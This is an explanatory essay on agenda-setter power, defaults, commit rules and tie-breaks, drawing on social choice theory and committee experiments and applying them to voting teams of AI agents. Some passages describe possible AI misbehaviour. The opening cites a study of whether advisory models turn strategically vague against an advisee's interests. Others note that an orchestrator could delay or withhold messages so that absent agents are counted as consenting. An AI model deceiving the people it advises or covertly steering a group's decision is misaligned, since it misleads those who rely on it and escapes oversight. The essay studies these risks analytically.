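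Models may also be able to act strategically without being inclined to. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models as advisers whose interests differed from those of the person they advised. By default, the models gave answers that revealed the truth. When told how many categories a strategic adviser would use, the reasoning models could work out the vague message that theory predicts, and the strongest did so 84% to 99% of the time. But in 29 of 32 conditions, that message would have left the adviser worse off, so the test doesn't show whether models stay honest when being vague would benefit them.

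If the agents vote honestly, the setter can use simpler methods than it would need against strategic voters. An orchestrator that sets the agenda can also make strategic voting harder by revealing only the current pair of options. Agents that don't know which votes come next can't plan for them, so they vote almost sincerely. The orchestrator might also rehearse the vote with copies of the agents to find out how they behave.

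The closest experiment to an agenda with AI voters is Fuad Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026). A language model played three representatives, each trying to get as many points as possible for its own group. One representative chose a single plan to put to a final vote, so the voters had no later vote to think about. With Qwen3-Next-80B and a unanimity rule, the voters accepted all 37 offers that helped everyone. In each of the other 83 cases, the representative whose group would lose points voted no. This was an easy task, since the voters had already passed a screening test and could see the relevant payoffs side by side, but voting correctly in the last round is the first step of backward induction.

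The setter did much worse. It needed to think only one vote ahead to see that a plan harming another group would fail, leaving its own group with the lower fallback payoff. In one set of 60 games, it offered such a plan 54 times, so it succeeded less often than it could have expected to by picking one of the four plans at random. When the setter also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, it made this mistake 29 times. Under majority rule, the setter could ignore one group and still pass a plan. In an earlier test with GPT-4.1, majorities passed 15 of 24 offers, and one group lost points in all 15.

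## What do commit rules, defaults and tie-breaks decide?

The three agents choosing between GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 can reach different results from the same rankings without any change to the agenda. Changing the rule for when a choice becomes final is enough. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, which beats GPT-3.5, which beats GPT-4, and these three models are the favourites of the accuracy, speed and brevity agents respectively. Suppose the team already runs GPT-3.5, which makes that model the default. If everyone votes sincerely, five possible commit rules work out as follows:

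| Commit rule | Result | Who gains | Must it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the first option to beat the default | Qwen1.5 | Whoever chose the default | Yes, after at most two votes |
| Adopt whatever stands at a deadline | Any of the three | Whoever sets the deadline or makes the last challenge | Yes |
| Restart the vote whenever a new option appears | A three-way tie | Agents about to lose, and whoever wrote the tie-break | Only if new options run out |
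| Require unanimity for any change | GPT-3.5 | Agents that like the default | Yes |
| Adopt a proposal unless someone objects | GPT-3.5, if every agent is watching | Whoever proposes while others aren't watching | Yes |

If the team adopts the first option to beat the default, and the default is GPT-3.5, the order of proposals doesn't affect the outcome when voters are sincere, because only Qwen1.5 can beat GPT-3.5. Changing the default does change the outcome. The team would adopt GPT-3.5 if the default were GPT-4, and GPT-4 if the default were Qwen1.5.

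The order does matter if the agents look ahead. When GPT-4 comes up first, the brevity agent can see that rejecting it leads to Qwen1.5, its last choice. So it votes for GPT-4 and against its own favourite, and GPT-4 passes. If the default is something all three agents dislike, such as having no model, every option beats it, so the first proposal wins.

With a deadline, as with the limit on challenges in the opening example, the result depends on how many successful challenges happen before the process stops. If the deadline is a time rather than a number of rounds, a fast agent has an advantage because it can wait to make its challenge until no other agent has time to respond.

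Restarting the vote for each new option seems fairer because agents can consider every option before the votes count. But once all three models are available, each agent votes for its own favourite, and a tie-break has to settle the result. If agents can write new options, the vote may never finish, because an agent that expects to lose can cancel the existing votes by submitting a new option or rewording an old one. Only a limit on time or on new options guarantees that the vote ends.

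If changes require unanimity, the team keeps GPT-3.5 because the brevity agent refuses to give it up. This rule can't produce a cycle if every agent ranks all the options, but the team can't replace whichever of the three models it ran first, because each is some agent's favourite.

Adopting proposals unless someone objects gives the same result as unanimity, as long as every agent sees each proposal in time. But an agent's failure to respond blocks a change under unanimity and counts as consent under the objection rule. If the brevity agent misses the notice, the team switches to Qwen1.5 and can't easily switch back, because the other two agents would object. An orchestrator that delivers messages late or allows little time for objections could gain a lot from this rule.

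### How a bad default helps the proposer

A default can give a proposer power even when there is no cycle. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied a setter who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the voters reject it, a default that the setter does not control takes effect. The setter is typically an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will approve.

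The five agents that share a computing account show how this works. Their favourite monthly limits are $10,000, $20,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $50,000. Suppose each agent prefers whichever limit is closer to its favourite, and accepts a proposal that is just as good for it as the default. An orchestrator that wants the highest possible limit may propose one figure:

| Default | Limit after the vote |
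|---|---|
| $0 | $40,000 |
| $10,000 | $30,000 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 |

The orchestrator needs three votes, so it needs at least one of the two agents that favour $20,000. If the default is $0, these agents accept anything up to $40,000, because $40,000 is as far from $20,000 as $0 is. If the default is $10,000, they accept only up to $30,000. Once the default reaches $20,000, they refuse any increase.

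The Condorcet winner is $20,000 in every row. Three of the five agents prefer it to $40,000 but never get to vote on it. They also can't wait for a better offer, because there won't be another one.

Anyone who would accept a proposal over a good default would also accept it over a worse one. So if the default becomes worse for everyone, every proposal that would have passed before would still pass, and larger ones might too.

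Oddly, this means voters may do better by giving the setter more freedom. If the orchestrator can spend $20,000 without asking, the default limit is $20,000 and it stays there. If the orchestrator needs approval for every dollar, the default is zero and it gets $40,000. Romer and Rosenthal made this point about *zero-base budgeting*, a reform then before the US Congress that would have made programmes justify their whole budget afresh at regular intervals. They warned that the threat of losing an essential programme could help its agency get more money, unless Congress reviewed each budget carefully.

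Their model also shows how a default can create a cycle. A highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and the three voters have single-peaked preferences over how much to spend on the new one. The default is to keep the old bridge, which those preferences don't cover because it isn't an amount of spending on a new bridge. If the old bridge is neither very bad nor very good, no option beats all the others. A single proposal from a setter still produces a decision, which Romer and Rosenthal count as an advantage of controlled agendas.

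By the same logic, a system that returns nothing when its agents fail to agree strengthens whoever makes the final proposal. A default that the agents find tolerable, such as the last version they accepted, would weaken the final proposer. Language models may not use this power well, however. In Fuad Ali's bargaining experiment, models with this kind of proposal power often made offers that failed.

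### Why every tie-break favours someone

The restart rule left the three agents with a tie. A deterministic tie-break, meaning one that always gives the same result for the same ballots, cannot settle it without favouring an agent or an option.

To treat agents alike, a rule must give the same result when agents swap ballots. To treat options alike, it must follow any exchange of names. If we exchange names on every ballot, the winner's name must change in the same way. The three ballots are:

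- Accuracy agent: GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5
- Speed agent: Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4
- Brevity agent: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5

Suppose the rule picks GPT-4, and we then replace GPT-4 with Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 with GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on every ballot. If the rule treats options alike, it must now pick Qwen1.5. But the accuracy agent now has the speed agent's old ballot, the speed agent has the brevity agent's, and the brevity agent has the accuracy agent's. The agents have only swapped ballots, so a rule that treats agents alike must still pick GPT-4. The rule can't pick both, and starting with either of the other models leads to the same contradiction.

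The proof covers every deterministic rule for choosing a winner from rankings. With three agents and three options, every cycle consists of these three rotated rankings, so any such rule must favour one of the agents or one of the options when a cycle occurs.

Larger groups can sometimes avoid this. If five agents rank three options, they can't divide evenly among the three rotated rankings, so a rule can use the uneven numbers to choose. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 when a deterministic rule can treat all agents and all options alike and never choose an option that everyone ranks below another. Such a rule exists if and only if every prime factor of the number of agents is larger than the number of options. Five agents can therefore handle up to four options and seven up to six, but nine can handle only two, because nine is divisible by three. When the number of agents is even, no such rule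 exists for two or more options.

When no such rule exists, designers have to decide whom or what to favour. *Breaking ties in collective decision-making* describes two common solutions. A fixed order of options treats the options unequally, and a designated tie-breaking agent treats the agents unequally. A lottery can treat everyone alike, but it leaves the result to chance.

### When a tie-breaking vote backfires

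The power to break ties can bring an agent its worst outcome, even though it seems like an advantage. Robin Farquharson described this *chair's paradox* in 1969, and *Where Power Resides in Committees* (Granic and Wagner, 2018) works through it with a cycle like ours. Three members vote once, at the same time, each for one option. The option with the most votes wins, but if all three vote differently, the chair's choice wins.

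Let the accuracy agent be the chair. If everyone votes sincerely, there is a three-way tie, and the chair gets GPT-4. But if the agents know each other's rankings and reason strategically, they will do the following:

- The accuracy agent votes for GPT-4. If the other two agree with each other, its vote makes no difference, and if they disagree, whatever it votes for wins.
- The brevity agent expects this. Voting for GPT-4 would guarantee its second choice, while voting for GPT-3.5 leads either to its first choice or to GPT-4 anyway. So it votes for GPT-3.5.
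- The speed agent can see that its favourite, Qwen1.5, won't get a second vote. It must choose between GPT-3.5, its second choice, and GPT-4, its last. So it votes for GPT-3.5 too.

GPT-3.5 wins by two votes to one, and the chair gets its last choice. The power to break ties made the chair's vote predictable and gave the other two agents a reason to vote together against it. Either of them would also get its last choice if it were the chair.

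This result requires a lot of reasoning, and people in laboratory committees don't always follow it. The other members must also know what the chair wants. Granic shows in *The Bayesian chair voting game* that if they are unsure, the chair gets its favourite in some equilibria. An AI agent with the tie-breaking vote may therefore do better if the other agents can't read its instructions.

The chair could also avoid its last choice by binding itself to vote for Qwen1.5, its second choice. The speed agent would then vote for Qwen1.5 as well, and Qwen1.5 would win.

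### Can a group agree to bind itself?

Binding a whole group is harder, because its members must first agree on what to bind themselves to. Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2018), in *Collective Commitment*, give the example of a legislature considering a moderate reform. If it passes the reform, there is some chance that it will be able to extend it into a radical one. The legislature has three equal groups of voters:

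- Group A gains 1 from the moderate reform and loses 2 from the radical one.
- Group B gains from either reform, but more from the radical one.
- Group C loses 2 from the moderate reform and gains 1 from the radical one.

Suppose there is a one-half chance that the moderate reform can be extended. Everyone knows that groups B and C will vote to extend it if they can. Groups A and C each expect to lose 0.5 on average, so they vote against the moderate reform and nothing changes.

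A promise to stop at the moderate reform does not solve the problem, because the three plans form a cycle. Groups A and B prefer that promise to the status quo. Groups B and C prefer a promise to extend the reform if possible over a promise to stop. Groups A and C prefer the status quo to a promise to extend.

Roessler and colleagues prove that this always happens under simple majority rule if the group faces a series of choices between two actions and nobody is ever indifferent. If a majority prefers some plan to the result without a binding agreement, that plan and that result are both part of a cycle. If one plan beats all others, it leads to the same result as having no binding agreement.

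The proof starts with a plan that differs from the unbound result and finds the last decision on which the two differ. Changing that decision to what the majority would choose at the time produces a plan that a majority prefers to the original. Repeating this step, working back from the end, eventually produces the unbound result, with a majority preferring each new plan to the one before it. If a majority also prefers the original plan to the unbound result, these preferences form a cycle.

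Rome is often said to have so few metro lines because archaeological finds would probably stop any new line and waste the investment. *The Roman metro problem*, an earlier version of the paper, takes its title from this explanation. A promise to finish the line whatever the builders find also belongs to a cycle of possible plans, although it looks like an obvious solution.

The result extends to other voting rules as long as they satisfy *power consistency*, which roughly means that whoever could decide a question when it arises can also decide it in advance. The condition fails, for example, if current members can bind future members who would otherwise have had the vote. When it fails, there are some preferences for which a binding plan beats everything else. Ruling out certain plans in advance, such as those that treat similar members differently, can also break the cycle.

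The four-plan example from the previous section shows why the rule for making binding agreements matters. A setter who proposed plans in real time could lead the three agents from A to B, although all of them preferred A. If a majority can bind the group, the agents still face a cycle, because agents 2 and 3 would rather commit to D than to A, and another majority would rather commit to a different plan than to D. If an agreement needs all three agents, they can settle on A, the only plan that every agent prefers to B. Requiring unanimity breaks power consistency, because later votes need only a majority. Developers who let agents lock in their votes might therefore do better to require unanimity for locking than a majority.

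### Restarts and fallbacks among AI agents

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a restart rule with four agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. At each step, an agent either votes for an existing answer or submits a new one. A new answer cancels all earlier votes so that every agent can consider it. Once all the agents have voted, the answer with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the tied agent listed first in the system's configuration wins. The winning agent then writes the final response, drawing on everyone's answers, so the tie-break also determines who controls the wording.

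The system rejects duplicate answers, but the process could still go on forever because a language model can keep rewording an answer. In the standard version, agents can't see the votes so far, which makes it harder for an agent to wait until it is losing and then force a restart.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 14.1% of votes ended without a majority for any answer. This rose to 23.2% when the agents could see which model had written each answer. GPT-5 then voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%. In 43 of the 46 questions without a majority, at least two agents voted for their own answers. These agents behaved much like our three, each backing its own favourite.

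The models' order in the configuration decided at most these questions, and probably fewer, because Tian and colleagues call every vote without a majority a tie, even a two-one-one split, which the leading answer still wins. In a true tie, the order could matter a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 68.2% of the questions correctly by itself, while the other three models each answered about 85% correctly. If a developer had listed Claude Sonnet 4 first, perhaps arbitrarily, its answer would have won every tie it was in.

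These questions have right answers, so a poor tie-break mainly reduces accuracy. Tutoring is more like a conflict between goals. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a tutor built from four agents. One breaks problems into steps (*scaffolding*), one corrects misconceptions, one motivates the student, and one encourages them to reflect (*metacognition*). Each agent drafts a response to a simulated student. The agents then criticise each other's drafts without knowing who wrote them, revise their own and vote.

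If the vote ends in a tie, the agents discuss the tied responses and vote again. If there is still a tie, the response from the highest-priority role wins. Scaffolding comes first, followed by misconceptions, motivation and metacognition. Qiu and Gill compared four ways of voting, with 240 simulated interactions for each:

| Voting method | Fallback needed | Early leader lost the final vote |
|---|---|---|
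| Plurality: one vote each | 10% | 70% |
| Ranked: points for each place | 5% | 59% |
| Cumulative: 25 points each to distribute | 3% | 56% |
| Approval: any number of responses | 14% | 64% |

Some voting rules produce more ties partly because they allow fewer possible totals. Under approval voting, four agents can give a response only zero to four approvals, so ties are common. Approval voting often led to deadlocks in Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments. Cumulative voting divides 100 points among the responses, which makes exact ties rare.

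Qiu and Gill warn against reading the four roles' fairly similar win counts under approval voting as balanced support, because the fallback priority order in effect decided some of the turns. It settled about 33 of the 234 turns, so it could account for nearly half of scaffolding's 69 wins. Metacognition has the lowest priority and can never win a tie, so all 70 of its wins must have come from voting. A different priority order would have changed the results even with the same votes.

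When the system committed to a response probably mattered more than how it broke ties. Qiu and Gill also held a vote before the agents revised their drafts, but didn't act on it. Under every method, the response that led this early vote lost the final one in more than half of the turns. A system that committed after the first vote would therefore usually have sent the student a response from a different agent. These reversals don't show that the preferences were circular, because the drafts changed between the two votes. The agents also voted under instructions to act as impartial assessors, which may have reduced the conflict between their roles.

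### When unanimous preferences form a cycle

Requiring unanimity prevents cycles only if every agent ranks all the options. *Ordering by Unanimity* (Canidio, 2026) studies this problem on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that run many separate applications. A blockchain carries out transactions one after another, and their order affects the results. For example, an exchange might need a price update to go through before any trade that relies on the price.

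Canidio proposes letting applications express preferences about this order. For any two transactions, only the applications that both of them use have a say. If these applications agree, the blockchain follows them, and otherwise a default order applies. But even unanimous preferences can then be circular:

- Application P handles transactions 1 and 2, and wants 1 to go first.
- Application Q handles transactions 2 and 3, and wants 2 to go first.
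- Application R handles transactions 3 and 1, and wants 3 to go first.

No two applications disagree about anything, because only one of them has a say over each pair. Yet no order satisfies all three.

Canidio's fallback takes the transactions in a cycle that involve more than one application with preferences, and moves whichever comes last in the default order behind the rest of the cycle. It repeats this until no cycle remains, which must happen eventually because the number of transactions is finite. If transaction 3 comes last in the default order, the result is 1, 2, 3, which goes against application R's preference. If transaction 1 comes last, the result is 2, 3, 1, which goes against application P's. Whoever controls the default order therefore chooses which application's preference is overridden. If the default order depends on fees, the transaction with the lowest fee moves back.

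An attacker can exploit the fallback by creating a cycle. Suppose two applications agree that transaction X should run before transaction Y. The attacker sets up another application and inserts two transactions, V and W, so that the preferred order runs from X to Y to V to W and back to X. If X comes last in the default order, the fallback runs X after Y, even though both original applications wanted X first. An agenda setter can change an outcome in the same way, by adding a well-chosen option to the list.

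Canidio proves that some transactions are safe even if an attacker controls the default order. Transactions that involve only one application with preferences always run in that application's preferred order. A transaction also keeps its place if the attacker can't create one that ranks above it, because it then can't be part of a cycle. One example is a price update that only an authorised sender can submit. No ordering rule can guarantee in advance that the remaining transactions run in an order that fits every application's preferences, because an attacker can always add a transaction that makes two applications' preferences conflict.

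The fallback has another disadvantage, which follows from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. With three or more options, no rule can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter total control, and rank each pair using only the voters' preferences over that pair. Canidio's rule doesn't meet the last condition, so the order of two transactions can depend on which other transactions are in their cycle.

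Teams of AI agents could face the same problem if each agent has a say only over the tasks it handles. An orchestrator that schedules work by asking the agents involved in each pair of tasks which should come first could get circular instructions, even if no two agents disagree. It would then need its own fallback.

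## What happened when laboratory committees were given an agenda setter?

The theorems on agenda power assume that a setter can predict how everyone will vote. In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried this on a real decision. A large flying club they belonged to was about to vote on how many aircraft to have and of which kinds. They designed the agenda to produce the fleet they wanted, and they reported in 1977 that the club chose it.

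In Levine and Plott's agendas, each vote splits the remaining options into two groups, and the members keep one group and discard the other until a single option is left. Members who don't know each other's preferences can't work out where these votes will lead, so Levine and Plott expected them to use rules of thumb. A member might vote to keep the group that contains their favourite, reject the group that contains their last choice, or keep the group that looks better on average.

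The setter has to guess which rule people will use to vote, and an agenda built on the wrong guess can fail. In the earlier example, three agents rank four plans A-B-C-D, D-A-B-C and C-D-A-B. Their first vote could be whether to keep A and B or C and D. If each agent votes for the pair that contains its favourite, C and D survive, and C then beats D. But if each agent votes against the pair that contains its last choice, A and B survive, and A then beats B.

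The club's vote is weak evidence by itself, because the members might have chosen the same fleet on any agenda. Plott and Levine followed it with laboratory experiments, in which they could set what each option was worth to each participant. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that someone who controls only the agenda can control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that the limits of this range were still unknown.

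### Where committees end up without a setter

To measure a setter's influence, we need to know what a group would have chosen without one. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) had groups of five choose a point on a blackboard. Each member had an ideal point and earned less money the further the group's choice was from it. Any member could propose a new point, which the group then compared with the current one, and a majority could end the meeting.

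Groups with a Condorcet winner ended at or near it. When the payoffs left no Condorcet winner, the groups surprisingly still ended close to the same place, although under the McKelvey–Schofield theorem majority votes could have led almost anywhere. Fiorina and Plott remarked that the pattern of results "does not explode". They also found that groups playing for low stakes behaved quite differently from groups playing for high stakes.

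In *Stopping rules for majority voting*, Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018) report a computerised repeat of the experiment that shows how small the scatter was. They used two of the original arrangements, which differ only by a 15-unit shift in one member's ideal point, enough to remove the Condorcet winner. Voting began about 167 units from the original Condorcet winner. Groups that could adjourn by majority vote ended an average of 7.7 units from that point when it was unbeaten and 16.1 units from it when it was not.

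Almost thirty years after the original experiment, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006), in *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, estimated the uncovered set (the points that beat every other point directly or through one intermediary) for a series of older experiments. They argued that it explained findings that had seemed incompatible. Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, reported that 12 of Fiorina and Plott's 15 groups without a Condorcet winner ended inside the uncovered set and another ended just outside it.

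Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, then ran 103 sessions of their own, with two arrangements of ideal points for each group size:

| Group size | Arrangement | Ended inside the uncovered set | Ended inside or very near it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | First | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 5 | Second | 17 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| 35 | First | 10 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
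| 35 | Second | 10 of 22 | 13 of 22 |

In the first row, the uncovered set filled 64% of the area in which no change would benefit everyone, so outcomes could easily fall inside it. In the second row, it filled only 18% of that area, yet 61% of the groups ended inside it, which is better evidence for the theory. Bianco and colleagues' claim that outcomes "overwhelmingly" lie in or near the set describes the groups of five better than the groups of 35, most of which ended outside it.

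A result in the uncovered set also doesn't prove that people voted strategically. Uncovered points tend to be central, so a group that wanted a fair compromise could often end there too. One of Dougherty and colleagues' groups stopped after a single round, at a point unusually far from where the other groups ended, because its members thought the result was fair.

Groups that make many decisions may be less predictable. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) had committees with fixed preferences decide repeatedly, and their choices drifted away from the Condorcet winner as the experiment went on. A team of AI agents that makes hundreds of decisions is more like these committees than like a committee that meets once.

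### Giving one member the power to stop

Dougherty and colleagues also tested how much one member gains from controlling the commit rule. They divided 245 people, mostly students, into 49 groups of five whose members could not talk to each other. Each participant received a $5 fee and could earn up to $18 more. Some groups adjourned by majority vote, some stopped after 15 minutes, and in the rest only one member, the chair, could end the voting. The chair's ideal point was 131 units from the Condorcet winner, farther than anyone else's.

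The averages for groups with a Condorcet winner were as follows:

| What ends the voting | Rounds of voting | Distance from Condorcet winner | Distance from chair's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.8 | 7.7 | 134.9 |
| Time limit | 11.7 | 22.6 | 131.7 |
| The chair | 32 | 52.7 | 80.0 |

In the first two rows, the last column gives the distance from the ideal point of the member who was in the same position as the chair but had no special power. The power to stop was valuable to the chair, who earned about $4.20 for a result 80 units from their ideal point and about $1.55 for one 135 units away.

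But when there was no Condorcet winner, the chair gained much less than theory predicted. The chair's ideal point was the only stable point in these groups, because at any other point some majority that included the chair would prefer to move. Yet they ended an average of 108 units from the chair's ideal, further than the groups that had a Condorcet winner.

Prolonging the meeting didn't help the chair either. In one group, the chair's first proposal passed and gave her a good result, but she let the voting continue. The next proposal took the group back towards the centre, and she never regained what she had lost in 60 rounds. The researchers had to stop four of the 16 chaired groups after at least 80 minutes.

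A proposer could also gain power by using the time limit. If members care only about their own payoffs, the first proposer should wait until time has almost run out and then propose its ideal point, which a majority will prefer to the distant default. A member tried this in only one of the 17 timed groups, and it failed. Two of the three members who voted no each gave up at least 58 cents by doing so. One of them found the idea of letting the proposer win "utterly repulsive".

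Another timed group moved from one point to a second and then straight back. Dougherty and colleagues call this cycling, but with five voters and no abstentions, a majority can reverse its choice between two points only if somebody changes their vote. The same pattern in a log of AI agents' votes would also indicate inconsistency rather than a cycle.

### Proposers who had to bargain

A setter who alone can make proposals should be even more powerful. In the economist William Niskanen's model of bureaucracy, an agency with this power has the same advantage as Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it proposer. Eavey and Miller tested this in the laboratory in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (1983) and found that the setter could bargain with the voters but could not impose its preferred outcome on them.

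*Sources of Bureaucratic Influence* (Altfeld and Miller, 1984) compared control of the agenda with control of information in the same committee setting, and found that either one could let an outsider move the committee away from the option that would otherwise have won a majority. Having both didn't necessarily help more than having one. An orchestrator often has both, since it chooses what the other agents see as well as what they vote on.

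Adding a rival proposer may not fix the problem. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, studied competing proposers in three-person committees and found that simply duplicating the setter's job was not enough. Eavey and Miller (1995), in *Subcommittee Agenda Control*, studied agendas divided among several setters. They found that setters responsible for different issues traded favours across them, although one standard theory assumes that each acts separately.

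The timing of the vote against the default can also limit a setter. Rick Wilson's 1986 committee experiments examined two procedures. In a *forward agenda*, the first proposal faces the default, and the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. In a *backward agenda*, the proposals compete with each other first, and the winner faces the default in the final vote. In the earlier triangle example, a forward agenda took three sincere agents from the central plan to plan R, which all of them liked less. If the central plan was the default, a backward agenda could not have done this, because all three would have rejected R in the final vote.

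Some agenda setters meet less resistance because their power is harder to see. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob report that a designer who chose a group's subcommittees, their chairs and the voting rules could steer its decisions about public goods towards the designer's own preferences. The participants still considered the mechanism fair, whereas people punished the member who ran down the clock in front of them.

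### Tie-breaking chairs did better than theory predicts

The *chair's paradox*, described in the previous section, is that a tie-breaking vote can give the chair its worst result. In the laboratory, the chair usually does better. Wagner and Granic (2017) found in *Tie-Breaking Power in Committees* that the chair got its favourite option much more often than theory predicts, largely because the other members didn't think far enough ahead to vote together against the chair.

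Breaking actual ties accounted for only part of the chair's advantage. Granic (2017), in a summary for the *Rotterdam Brown Bag Seminars*, attributes most of it to the way the tie-breaking rule changes which combinations of votes produce which outcomes. If three members each vote for one of three options, there are 27 possible combinations. The chair's choice wins in 21 of them, losing only when the other two members agree on something else. Either other member's choice wins in only 15. The chair therefore has an advantage whenever the others vote haphazardly, and loses it only if they coordinate.

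Granic and Wagner found that the legitimacy of the chair's tie-breaking power affected how people voted, but making the power more noticeable did not.

### Would the same limits hold back a setter of AI agents?

Fairness was the most visible limit on human setters. Some people gave up money to stop a proposer from profiting by a trick. AI agents might do the same if they have learned human norms from their training data, or they might accept any offer slightly better than the default because they are instructed to get the best result they can. In Fuad Ali's bargaining experiment, AI voters told to pursue their own group's interests didn't always protect a minority. The experiment didn't test whether they would accept a loss to punish a setter, so any claim that they would is conjecture. The idea that agents would defer to one with an official title, such as "coordinator", is also conjecture.

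Voters who can communicate could resist a setter by agreeing to reject the setter's offers. The evidence from people is mixed. Fiorina and Plott found that talking made little difference to their groups, while *Experiments on the Core* (1981) reports that with open discussion, a committee's choice depends on more than whether it has a Condorcet winner. AI agents can exchange messages much faster than people, but often only through an orchestrator, which could delay or withhold them, something a human setter in a room full of people can't easily do. These experiments can't show whether AI agents would use a private channel to organise against a setter.

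Confusion helped the tie-breaking chair, whose opponents failed to coordinate, but it can also leave an agenda setter with no advantage. Casella (2008), in *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, studied committees that vote on a series of yes-or-no proposals, with a bonus vote that each member can add to one of them. In theory, a chair who chooses the order of the proposals can gain by using it to convey information. In the laboratory, participants struggled to find the strategies that did this and mostly used the bonus vote on the proposal they cared about most. As a result, Casella found, controlling the order made no real difference to anyone's payoff.

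The direct evidence on AI agents comes from Ali's experiment, in which the setters made frequent mistakes but the voters did not. That combination protects the group, but it may not last, because a more capable model could be a better setter, or a developer could give the setter a program that computes the winning agenda. Voters would need to do more than vote correctly in the final vote to resist that agenda.

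Human committees also stop because voting takes effort. *Equilibrium Results in Committee Settings* (1987) argues that even small costs of decision-making can produce stable outcomes when options are considered in sequence. Dougherty and colleagues had to end one session because a participant needed to leave for a class. AI agents have no such reason to stop, and another round of voting may cost a fraction of a cent. A setter could therefore try the long sequences of votes that the McKelvey–Schofield theorem allows but a human committee would not sit through. This is an inference from the low cost of voting, and it would not hold if the developer capped rounds or charged agents for each proposal.

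It is less clear what would count as high stakes for an AI agent. Fiorina and Plott found a difference between high and low payoffs, which suggests that people need a reason to care about the result, though that reason may not have to be money. In *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) gave committee members preferences without paying them, and the results compared well with those of paid experiments. An instruction to pursue a goal might work similarly on a language model. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents weaker and stronger versions of the instruction and seeing whether the group's choices change.

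## Have agenda setters steered real legislatures through cycles?

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that cycles run through the history of legislatures and that clever politicians exploit them. He called this skill *heresthetic*. A politician who is losing on one issue brings in a second issue that splits the winning side. As Dowding explains in *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006), Riker thought that no result could be trusted to express the will of the people, because any result might partly reflect the agenda or strategic voting.

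In 2003 the political scientist Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's historical cases and rejected all of them. One of these, a school bill that failed in the US House of Representatives in 1956, illustrates their disagreement.

### The Powell amendment

The bill offered the states federal money to build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment that would deny the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. The House could therefore end up with the original bill, the amended bill or no bill. Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013) retells Riker's account, in which three blocs ranked these options as follows:

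| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

Any two of the three blocs made a majority. Northern and southern Democrats preferred the original bill to no bill. Republicans and northern Democrats preferred the amended bill to the original. Republicans and southern Democrats preferred no bill to the amended one, so the majority preferences formed a cycle.

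On 5 July 1956 the House adopted Powell's amendment by 225 votes to 192, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, and then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. Passing no bill was the default, so it came up last, against whichever version of the bill survived the first vote. It won, as the default always does in a cycle of three options when everyone votes sincerely.

Riker noted that a legislator could deliberately sink a bill by writing an amendment that would pass but make the amended bill fail. Powell, however, wanted desegregated schools, and the opponents of school aid gained from his amendment.

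The northern Democrats ended up with their last choice. Riker had to explain why they didn't vote against the amendment, which would have gotten them their second choice. The accuracy agent in the earlier example made that kind of compromise when it gave up on GPT-4 to avoid GPT-3.5.

### Mackie's rebuttal

In *Assuming irrational actors*, Mackie (2003) finds two versions of Riker's story. In the first, either members' preferences really formed a cycle, or the opponents of school aid voted strategically to defeat a bill that most members wanted. In the second, Riker no longer claimed that the preferences really formed a cycle, and he revised his estimates of what members preferred. He also argued that the northern Democrats couldn't risk voting strategically, because their constituents would have seen only a vote against desegregation.

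Mackie answers that when the same issues returned to the House in 1957, the same legislators did vote strategically against the desegregation amendment. If their constituents had prevented them from doing so in 1956, it is hard to see why they could do so a year later.

This is good evidence against Riker's second version, but it doesn't rule out a cycle. The members may have learned from the first defeat what a vote for the amendment would lead to. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers argued in 1990 that members who are unsure of one another's preferences can reach results they would avoid if they knew more.

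Mackie makes a similar case against every other alleged cycle he could find. According to Dowding, critics count only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation in the Riker school's survey of nearly 3,000 years of politics, and Mackie argues that in each one the manipulation either didn't happen or is supported by very weak evidence. Mackie accepts that manipulation is possible and that politicians try it, but holds that nobody has shown it succeeding. He also argues that to show someone manipulated a vote, one has to know what the voters preferred, which Riker himself said votes can't reveal.

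### What the roll calls leave open

The House's records list how every member voted on the amendment and on the amended bill. But the House never voted on the original bill against no bill, which is the third comparison needed for a cycle. Some of it can be inferred from the other two votes, if members were sincere:

| Amendment | Amended bill | Possible rankings, best first | Original bill over no bill? |
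|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Amended, original, none; or amended, none, original | Unknown, probably yes |
| Yes | No | None, amended, original | No |
| No | Yes | Original, amended, none | Yes |
| No | No | Original, none, amended; or none, original, amended | Unknown |

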